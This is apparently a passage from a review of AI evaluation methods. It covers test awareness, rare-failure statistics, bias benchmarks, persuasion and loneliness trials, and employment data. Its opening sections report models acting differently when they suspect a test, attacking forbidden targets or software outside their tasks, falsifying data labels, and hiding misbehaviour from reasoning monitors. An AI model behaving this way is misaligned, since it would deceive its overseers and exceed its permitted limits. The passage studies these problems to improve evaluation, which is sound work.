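When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model takes a dangerous shortcut in 1% of the cases it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real interactions for tests, it will take the shortcut in 0.2% of tests and 0.8% of real interactions, so the tests would understate the real rate by a factor of four.

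OpenAI uses another model to read the tested model's reasoning and distinguish "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Metagaming means thinking about how it will be graded or monitored, while oversight gaming means appearing to act on those thoughts in a way that undermines the result. This method depends on interpreting the reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

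A model can know it is in a test without knowing which behaviour the testers are watching, as one of OpenAI's hacking tests illustrates. The model had to solve very difficult problems while an easier target, which it had no permission to attack, was available. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Astra often reasoned about the test, but mostly about whether the problem was intentionally impossible.

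A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested, because it may think its actions have no real consequences. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would overstate the danger in real use. But in earlier real incidents, other developers' models wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were fake before acting outside their permitted limits.

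Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence that this awareness affects behaviour than reading the model's written reasoning does. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, while removing that reasoning could increase them. At least some good behaviour in tests therefore depends on the model detecting that it is being tested.

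### Realistic tests and model internals

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one. A language model simulated the responses of the tools Astra used. Another model then tried to pick the original from the two versions. It chose Astra's version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

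Astra's reasoning still mentioned a test more often than that figure would lead one to expect. It did so in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative because a mixture of models produced the original traffic. But GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and may have missed clues that Astra detected.

The simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was 57% in tasks where neither model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, so voiced suspicion doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still could. OpenAI's monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the reduction may therefore be due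 to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Testers also lose some control when they use realistic tests. Ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so testers still need artificial scenarios to see what it would do if it had that chance.

A second remedy is to read the model's internal activity with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. Probing doesn't require the model to answer honestly, but a probe may be detecting the format of the prompts rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

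Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some misaligned behaviour rose modestly, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This is evidence that awareness of being tested had improved the model's results, although the intervention might also have disturbed other parts of its thinking. Outside testers usually can't do this with leading commercial models, because they have no access to the models' internals.

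### What a clean result can rule out

A test may also find no failures because they are rare. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, it is

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.03%. If people have 10 million conversations a day with the model, that result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure.

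Apollo's tests of Astra show how easily a small test can miss a rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. That result puts an upper bound of 0.015% on Astra's falsification rate, but only for prompts with that explanation.

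The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester notices every failure. If the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts run 100 times each, and failure depends almost entirely on the prompt, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

Test prompts are also not a random sample of what users ask. Many are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its challenging safety prompts do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.4% in the hacking test comes from the hardest problems OpenAI could select, so it doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work. Tests can also underestimate problems by leaving out situations that the testers didn't think of. Even OpenAI's sample of real tasks came from its own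 staff, whose work differs from its customers'.

Suppose 1% of conversations are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails in 5% of those. With 10 million conversations a day, the model would fail 5,000 times a day, but the tester could run the existing prompts a million times without seeing one of these failures.

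## What tests of societal impact cover and what they leave out

Some of Anthropic's models scored zero for bias on BBQ without answering the questions, because of how the test calculates its score.

### How BBQ scores bias

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 questions, made by filling 325 templates with different names and group labels. Each template is based on a documented stereotype. One describes a book club with two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks who was forgetful. The model can choose the older organiser, the younger one, or an answer such as "not known", which is correct because the description doesn't include that information. A longer version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, which makes the younger organiser the right answer.

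Both versions also come with the opposite question, about who was *not* forgetful. A model that names the older person both times tends to name older people but isn't linking age to forgetfulness, and BBQ measures only that link.

The bias score uses only the answers that name a person. If *b* is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype, the score on the longer versions is

*s* = 2*b* − 1

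This is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype and −1 if every answer goes against it. On the short versions, Parrish and colleagues multiply by the model's error rate, because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent:

*s* = (1 − accuracy) × (2*b* − 1)

A model might answer "not known" to 60 of 100 short questions and name a person in the other 40. If 30 of those 40 answers fit the stereotype, *b* is 0.75 and the bias score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

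Very different models can score zero. A model that picks one of the two people at random scores about zero, since about half its guesses fit the stereotype. On the short questions, a model that reads carefully scores zero by always answering "not known", and so does a model that gives that answer to every question, short or long. On the longer questions, the model that always answers "not known" names nobody, so *b* is zero divided by zero and the testing software has to fill in a value.

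These models differ in accuracy on the longer questions. The careful reader gets nearly all of them right, the guesser about half, and the third model none. Some later researchers therefore report usefulness alongside bias. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of "vacuous neutrality" in small models, adds a measure of how well each model answers, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of question.

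A model that answers correctly and has a bias score of zero has still passed only a narrow test, because most categories of bias have only 25 templates, and all the templates concern stereotypes found in the English-speaking United States. Parrish and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that a model is unbiased.

### What developers and outsiders report

Bias is only one of the effects a developer could test for. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed how often developers and outside researchers report on seven kinds of social impact. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports developers had published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly peer-reviewed studies and leaderboards from outside organisations. Some members of the survey team had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

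Sixteen annotators scored each release report from 0 to 3 in every category. A report got 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Two annotators independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

The table shows the share of release reports that scored 0, and the number of results from outside evaluators. A study that tested ten models for bias can count as ten results.

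| Category | Release reports with nothing | Results from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 91.9% | 0 |

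The figures for environmental and financial costs overstate how much information the reports contain, because a report could score 1 just by naming the chips used for training. Outsiders can partly make up for developers' silence on bias or hate speech by testing the model themselves, but testing can't reveal working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

Outside evaluators also gave more detail, averaging 2.64 compared with 0.77 for developers. These averages exaggerate the difference because a release report gets a zero for every category it omits, while an outside study is scored only on the categories it covers. Without the zeros, the survey's figures imply an average of about 1.8 for developers, which is still clearly lower.

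Developers have also reported less over time. These yearly averages come from the survey's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of release reports in each quarter.

| Year | Release reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
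| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Reuel and colleagues also found the decline within individual companies, so new developers who never reported much could explain only part of it. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent one. The overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the last quarter of the data, but with only 11 reports it is too early to call this a recovery.

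Interviews with ten people at organisations that build models suggest that the lack of reporting on societal impact is partly deliberate. One interviewee at a company said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Privacy and working conditions present a different problem, because there are few reliable methods for evaluating them.

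The survey measures whether developers report test results, not how good their tests are. A release report that gave Anthropic's bias score of zero and named BBQ as the benchmark would probably have scored 2 out of 3.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), checked which benchmark results developers had published for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It covered nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The second group includes BBQ and tests of factual accuracy, security and manipulation. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 responsible-AI results.

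A developer with an empty cell may still have tested its model. Stanford HAI notes that companies run internal evaluations and ask people to probe their models for harmful behaviour. A developer that replaced BBQ with a better bias test would also have an empty cell. But buyers can't compare two models if each developer uses its own private test. Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images, so they don't provide this comparison either.

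### Three levels of evaluation

Even if every developer scored 3 in all seven categories, the reports would contain little information about how models affect society. Reuel and colleagues deliberately limited their survey to properties that a developer can assess before anyone uses the model. They left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which depend on how people use it.

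A team at Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to organise the wider task. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three levels and use misinformation as their example:

| Level | What evaluators examine | Question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data and its outputs | How often does the model produce false statements? |
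| Human interaction | People using the model for some purpose | Do people believe the false statements? |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy, the environment and society | Does public trust in shared media decline? |

"Capability" is a broad term here. It includes a model's stereotypes and energy use as well as its skills.

The answer at one level doesn't determine the answer at the next. A model that is rarely wrong may mislead more people than one that often makes false statements, if users of the first have stopped checking what they read while the second has clearly labelled output and users who still check it. Whether the errors then damage public knowledge depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers and on what people expect from the media.

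Weidinger and colleagues borrow this approach from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a system by testing each component and adding up the results. That worked for constrained industrial processes, but in complex systems where people and software interact freely, accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Most AI benchmarks still test a component rather than the whole system.

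Evaluators don't have to complete the levels in order, and the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, if a model works worse for one group of users, evaluators may first notice this in a study of people using the model, and the gap may be an early sign of wider inequality.

### Why a set of questions can't reach the higher levels

Research on companion chatbots shows the difference between the first two levels. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts that people might send to a chatbot they treat as a friend. It sorts replies by whether they encourage companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. A reply counts as encouraging companionship if, for example, the chatbot pretends to be human or draws the user away from other relationships. In tests of four models, replies that encouraged companionship were more common than replies that maintained boundaries.

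INTIMA provides useful information about the models, but it has no users, so it can't measure how many people become dependent on them. Dependence is a change in a person that may develop over months of conversation, and the same reply could comfort one user and isolate another who has nobody else to talk to.

Another study in the same review analysed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of Replika, a companion app, had shared in an online community. The researchers found harms that a test of single replies would miss, including cases where users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot. The excerpts show that these harms occur in real conversations, but not how common they are, because people who share their conversations online may not be typical users.

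Tests of persuasion have a similar problem. A developer can have one model write a hundred political arguments and a second model rate them, but the ratings don't measure whether the arguments change people's opinions. Even a test with human listeners would not predict the effect on an election, which also depends on how many voters the arguments reach and what rival campaigns do. If a chatbot reaches 1% of voters and changes the votes of 5% of them, it changes 0.05% of all votes. If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out.

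A test such as GDPval, which compares a model's work with a professional's, can identify jobs that might change, but it can't measure how many people will lose their jobs, because that depends largely on employers and their customers. If a new model lets each translator do twice as much work, a firm with 100 translators needs only 50 to meet the same demand. But if translation becomes cheaper and customers order twice as much, the firm still needs all 100. The model's score on a translation benchmark would be the same in both cases.

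More or harder questions wouldn't solve this. In each of these examples the effect occurs outside the model, so someone has to observe people or institutions to measure it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also points out that some effects, such as political polarisation, appear only when very many people use a system.

### Whose idea of harm

Evaluators must decide what counts as bias or harm before they can test for it. Weidinger and colleagues write that evaluation is "never neutral", because evaluators choose what to examine, how to measure it and which results are good enough.

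Parrish and colleagues took most of BBQ's categories from characteristics that US employment law protects, and added physical features such as weight. They required evidence that each stereotype had caused harm or that people regarded it as negative, and accepted research, news reports, Wikipedia lists and personal blogs as evidence. This let them include harms that researchers hadn't studied, but a different team could reasonably have chosen different stereotypes.

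Some of the stereotypes also reflect real averages. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that older people are more likely to have trouble hearing, but they still count it as an error to conclude that a particular older person does when the text gives no evidence of it. That rule is sensible for a reading test, but a doctor deciding whom to screen for hearing loss would be wrong to ignore age. Stanford HAI makes the general point that a measure of fairness suited to a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis.

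Improving one property can also make another worse. Stanford HAI reports studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two. If a developer combined them in a single "societal impact" score, the ranking of models could depend on the weights the developer chose.

Differences between languages are easier to measure than fairness, but an average can hide them. One benchmark in the AI Index tests commonsense reasoning in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of the Cerkno area:

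| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% |

Stanford HAI describes the larger drops as a loss of close to half the models' accuracy. This understates them, because each question has two possible answers and guessing would score 50%. Mistral's and Meta's models did little better than chance in the dialect. All three models are now old, but a test in standard Slovenian alone would not have shown the problem.

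Local tests can also change how models rank. On a group of Arabic benchmarks, a model from the regional company Arabic.ai scored 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81. Arabic.ai helped develop the evaluation, so the result calls for some caution. Regional models don't always lead, either. In a similar ranking for more than 20 Indian languages, the top models were from OpenAI and Google.

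To be valid in another society, a bias test needs new questions written by someone who knows that society. If BBQ were only translated, it would still test for American stereotypes and could miss prejudices about caste, region or dialect that matter more to local users. People within that society may also disagree about what is offensive.

### Do these effects belong to the model?

A more basic objection is that models don't have societal impacts at all, because the effects come from the organisations that use them. The same model might suggest recipes in one product and reject job applicants in another. Its developer may not know about the hiring product, and the employer decides whether a person reviews the rejections. On this view, testing the model alone can't measure effects on employment.

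The objection is largely right about employment but wrong about the energy used in training and the pay of data labellers, since the developer consumes that energy and pays for the labelling before any customer uses the model. It is also weak when the developer runs the product itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the company then decides how the chatbot presents itself and what it does when a user seems to be in distress. Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI developers often have some control over interactions between the levels.

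Many products may use the same model, so a flaw in it can spread to all of them. Reuel and colleagues note that buyers commonly rely on the developer's published results instead of running their own tests. An employer should still check its hiring tool on real applications, but it would be wasteful for a thousand employers to separately discover the same stereotype in the model they share.

The best argument for testing models on their own is that developers can find problems before anyone uses a model to judge real people. Parrish and colleagues gave BBQ to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model of the time. One template described two students' rooms without saying which was messy. When asked whose room was sloppy, the model named the obese student 80% of the time and never the thinner one. It named the thinner student 89% of the time, and never the obese one, when asked whose room was neat.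 These figures come from only 72 questions, but the pattern is clear enough for a developer to investigate.

Such tests also take fairly little work to reuse once they exist. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), building BBQ took about two person-years of work, spread across eight people and six months. One Anthropic engineer then got the test running in a week, although the company spent months comparing BBQ with similar tests before it trusted the results. After that, a developer can repeat the test on every new version of a model, while a study of dependence might have to follow users for months.

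A bad result at this level is often more informative than a good one. If a model does no better than chance in a dialect, a developer can tell without a user study that it will serve its speakers poorly. After a good result, the developer still has to find out whether those speakers can use the product and whether it helps them.

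## How effects on people and society can be measured

To measure a model's effect on people, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to decide at random who uses the model. Nobody can do that for a whole labour market, so economists compare jobs that AI affects to different degrees and try to account for the other differences between them.

### A persuasion contest between AI and people

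In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used random assignment to test whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. Participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people who talked to that persuader and the control group, in points on a 100-point scale.

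The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
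| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI therefore moved opinion by about 13 points. Most of the debaters returned for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human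 persuaders, who could paste in prepared answers in ordinary work.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

A further experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference (plausible range 11.3p to 18.1p), because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

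Most of the effect on opinion had disappeared by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The 13-point figure is therefore more relevant to a conversation just before an election than to one held the previous winter.

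The experiment is strong evidence about what happens once a conversation takes place. It doesn't show how often such conversations would occur outside the study, because the participants were paid volunteers and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas a voter can ignore an unwanted message. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive.

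### Trials of chatbot use and loneliness

A single session can't reveal dependence on a chatbot, and surveys of existing users leave cause and effect unclear. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, but could not determine whether chatbots had replaced friends or people with few friends had turned to chatbots.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which followed almost 1,000 people for four weeks. Each participant used a text chatbot, a voice chatbot with a neutral manner or a voice chatbot with an engaging one. The researchers also varied whether participants had personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any topic. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*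 (2025), lists the outcomes, which included loneliness, scored from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5. The researchers registered their questions in advance so that they couldn't pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

The most consistent pattern was that participants who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned how much each person used it, so, as with the surveys, lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, a trial would have to set a daily limit for a random half of the participants and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other, including people who ignored the limit. Excluding those people would make the groups depend on participants' own choices again.

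The trial also gave every participant a chatbot, so a harm common to all three kinds of chatbot would not show up as a difference between groups. Rare harms are hard to detect too. The three kinds of chatbot and three kinds of conversation made nine groups of about 110 people each. If one user in a hundred became severely dependent, each group would contain about one such person, who would hardly change the group's average. Four weeks may also be too short. Participants received $100 for completing the study, so some may have kept using a chatbot they would otherwise have given up.

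### Records of what people do with a model

Developers already hold records of millions of real conversations. Anthropic publishes statistics about its own users' conversations in a series called the Economic Index. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript in a sample, such as whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use and how much Claude decided for itself (Anthropic, 2026). This means no person has to read the transcripts to produce the statistics. The company publishes totals, and merges occupations with few users into larger groups to protect privacy.

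In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), for example, Claude sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations accounted for 17% of chat conversations, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Another label separates "automation", where Claude does a task with little input from the user, from more collaborative use. A request to translate a document counts as automation, as does asking for an edited email and then a more casual version.

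How Anthropic samples conversations can change the results substantially. Earlier editions used samples from a single week, such as 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). The June edition sampled every day and found that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US deadline for tax returns, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would therefore have overstated how often people usually talk to Claude about tax.

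Labelling errors matter most for rare kinds of conversation. Suppose 1% of conversations show signs of emotional dependence, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. The measured rate would be about 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. Outside researchers can't check for this using only published totals, because they would need to compare the labels with the conversations.

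Anthropic's users are also unlike the general population. The June report links usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Another problem is that Anthropic assigns each task in the conversation records to the occupation that usually does it, regardless of who made the request. Managers made up 23% of the people surveyed, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers were probably using Claude for other tasks.

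The records contain nothing about people who don't use Claude, and little about what happens after a conversation ends. A document that someone sends to a client looks the same as one they delete. The survey helps a little, since 86% of respondents said AI made them faster, but the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether it had made them faster. Users who handed over whole tasks were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than other users. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may delegate so much because they are enthusiastic about AI.

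### Employment among young workers

Payroll and survey data cover people whether or not they use AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

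Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving. A gap between two groups also counts a shift from one to the other twice. If each group starts with 100 workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the groups end up with 90 and 110, which is a gap of 18% with no fall in total employment.

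It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and accounted for other differences between occupations. The intervals here are calculated from their standard errors.

| Differences taken into account | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
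| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, in which case the first row overstates AI's effect. But AI may also be replacing knowledge that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and unexposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present the figures as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect.

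*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Junior staff are harder to supervise and train from a distance, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people. Remote work and AI also affect many of the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both and electricians near the bottom, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

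Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard said that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI* (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

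Remote work probably explains some of the decline, but is unlikely to explain all of the gap in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their estimate only fell from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude for automation, a pattern that remote work doesn't obviously explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count everyone in a job, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, and they don't claim to rule out strong effects of AI.

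In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly US government survey to look for an effect of AI on unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 through the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

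The summer unemployment rate was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. Summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. An extra percentage point of unemployment caused by AI would be hard to see amid that much ordinary variation. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café also counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but compatible with fewer young people getting the jobs they trained for.

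### Results that arrive after newer models

By the time researchers have measured an effect, people are often using different models. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their conversations between October 2025 and May 2026, using models including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra was out by the time they finished the follow-up. If the time horizon for software tasks doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated, it grows about fivefold in the ten months between a typical conversation and the follow-up. Even usage data, the fastest of these methods, can be out of date. Anthropic's January 2026 edition described conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the more capable Opus 4.5 came out just after the sampling period.

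Results from older models are most likely to hold for later ones when they depend on human limitations. In the persuasion experiment, participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and their opinions drifted back over the following months. With a newer model, people would still not have time to check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and their memory would work the same way.

Later models can also usually do at least what an earlier model has been shown to do. They can presumably produce as many claims as Claude Opus 4.6 did, although a developer could train them to refuse to campaign. The size of AI's lead is harder to predict. A more capable model may gain little if the limit is how much people can read, but it may gain a lot if choosing the right argument for each person matters.

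Findings that a model made little or no difference are the least likely to last. This applies to the novice biology trial and METR's first trial with programmers, both of which used models from 2025. Findings on dependence could change in either direction, because a developer can make a chatbot warmer or more distant in a single update.

Employment effects can grow even if models stop improving, because firms take time to reorganise. They may appear sooner where contracts are short. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of an online freelance platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

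Including an old model alongside the new one can help keep trials useful. If a model moved opinion by 13 points in one experiment and a new model moved it by 15 in a later one, the increase might come from the new model or from a different group of participants. Testing both models on the same group would separate these explanations. But this requires many more people, because with the same amount of random variation, detecting a two-point difference between models takes about 40 times as many conversations as detecting a 13-point effect.

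### Incident reports

Reports of incidents can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for in trials or statistics. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's cyber evaluation is an example. Even a single well-documented case like this gives testers a scenario to reproduce.

A count of incidents is much harder to interpret, because the number of uses is usually unknown. Suppose a public database receives 20 reports of dangerous medical advice one year and 50 the next. If the number of medical conversations grew from one billion to five billion, the number of reports per conversation halved. Developers could supply the number of conversations, since they can count them by subject, as Anthropic does.

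A count of reported incidents leaves out those that go unreported, but comparing two independent reporting systems would allow a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one system contains 40 incidents and the other 30, with 12 appearing in both. The first system then recorded 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. This estimate will usually be too low, because dramatic incidents are likely to be reported to both systems and minor ones to neither.

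Investigators also have to work out whether the model caused the harm. If a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and one person in 100,000 has a psychiatric emergency each week for unrelated reasons, about 1,000 users will have one each week. Some of them will have talked to the chatbot that day. The transcript is often the best evidence, because it can show whether the chatbot encouraged the person or urged them to get help.

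Some harms go unreported because there is no single event to notice. A person may see friends a little less each month without connecting the change to a chatbot. A graduate who isn't hired can't know whether the company gave the work to an AI model.

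## What a fuller system of evaluation would have to cover

A company choosing a translation model and an economist studying young programmers' jobs need different evidence. The table lists five questions people ask about AI models, with a suitable method for answering each.

| Question | Suitable method | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better at a task? | Give every model the same new tasks and harness, several times each | Tasks that no developer has trained on, and the result of every run | The organisation running the test |
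| What is the most a model can do? | Try several harnesses and large budgets, have experts assess the hardest work, and run uplift studies | A version of the model that doesn't refuse, and full records of its attempts | Mostly the developer |
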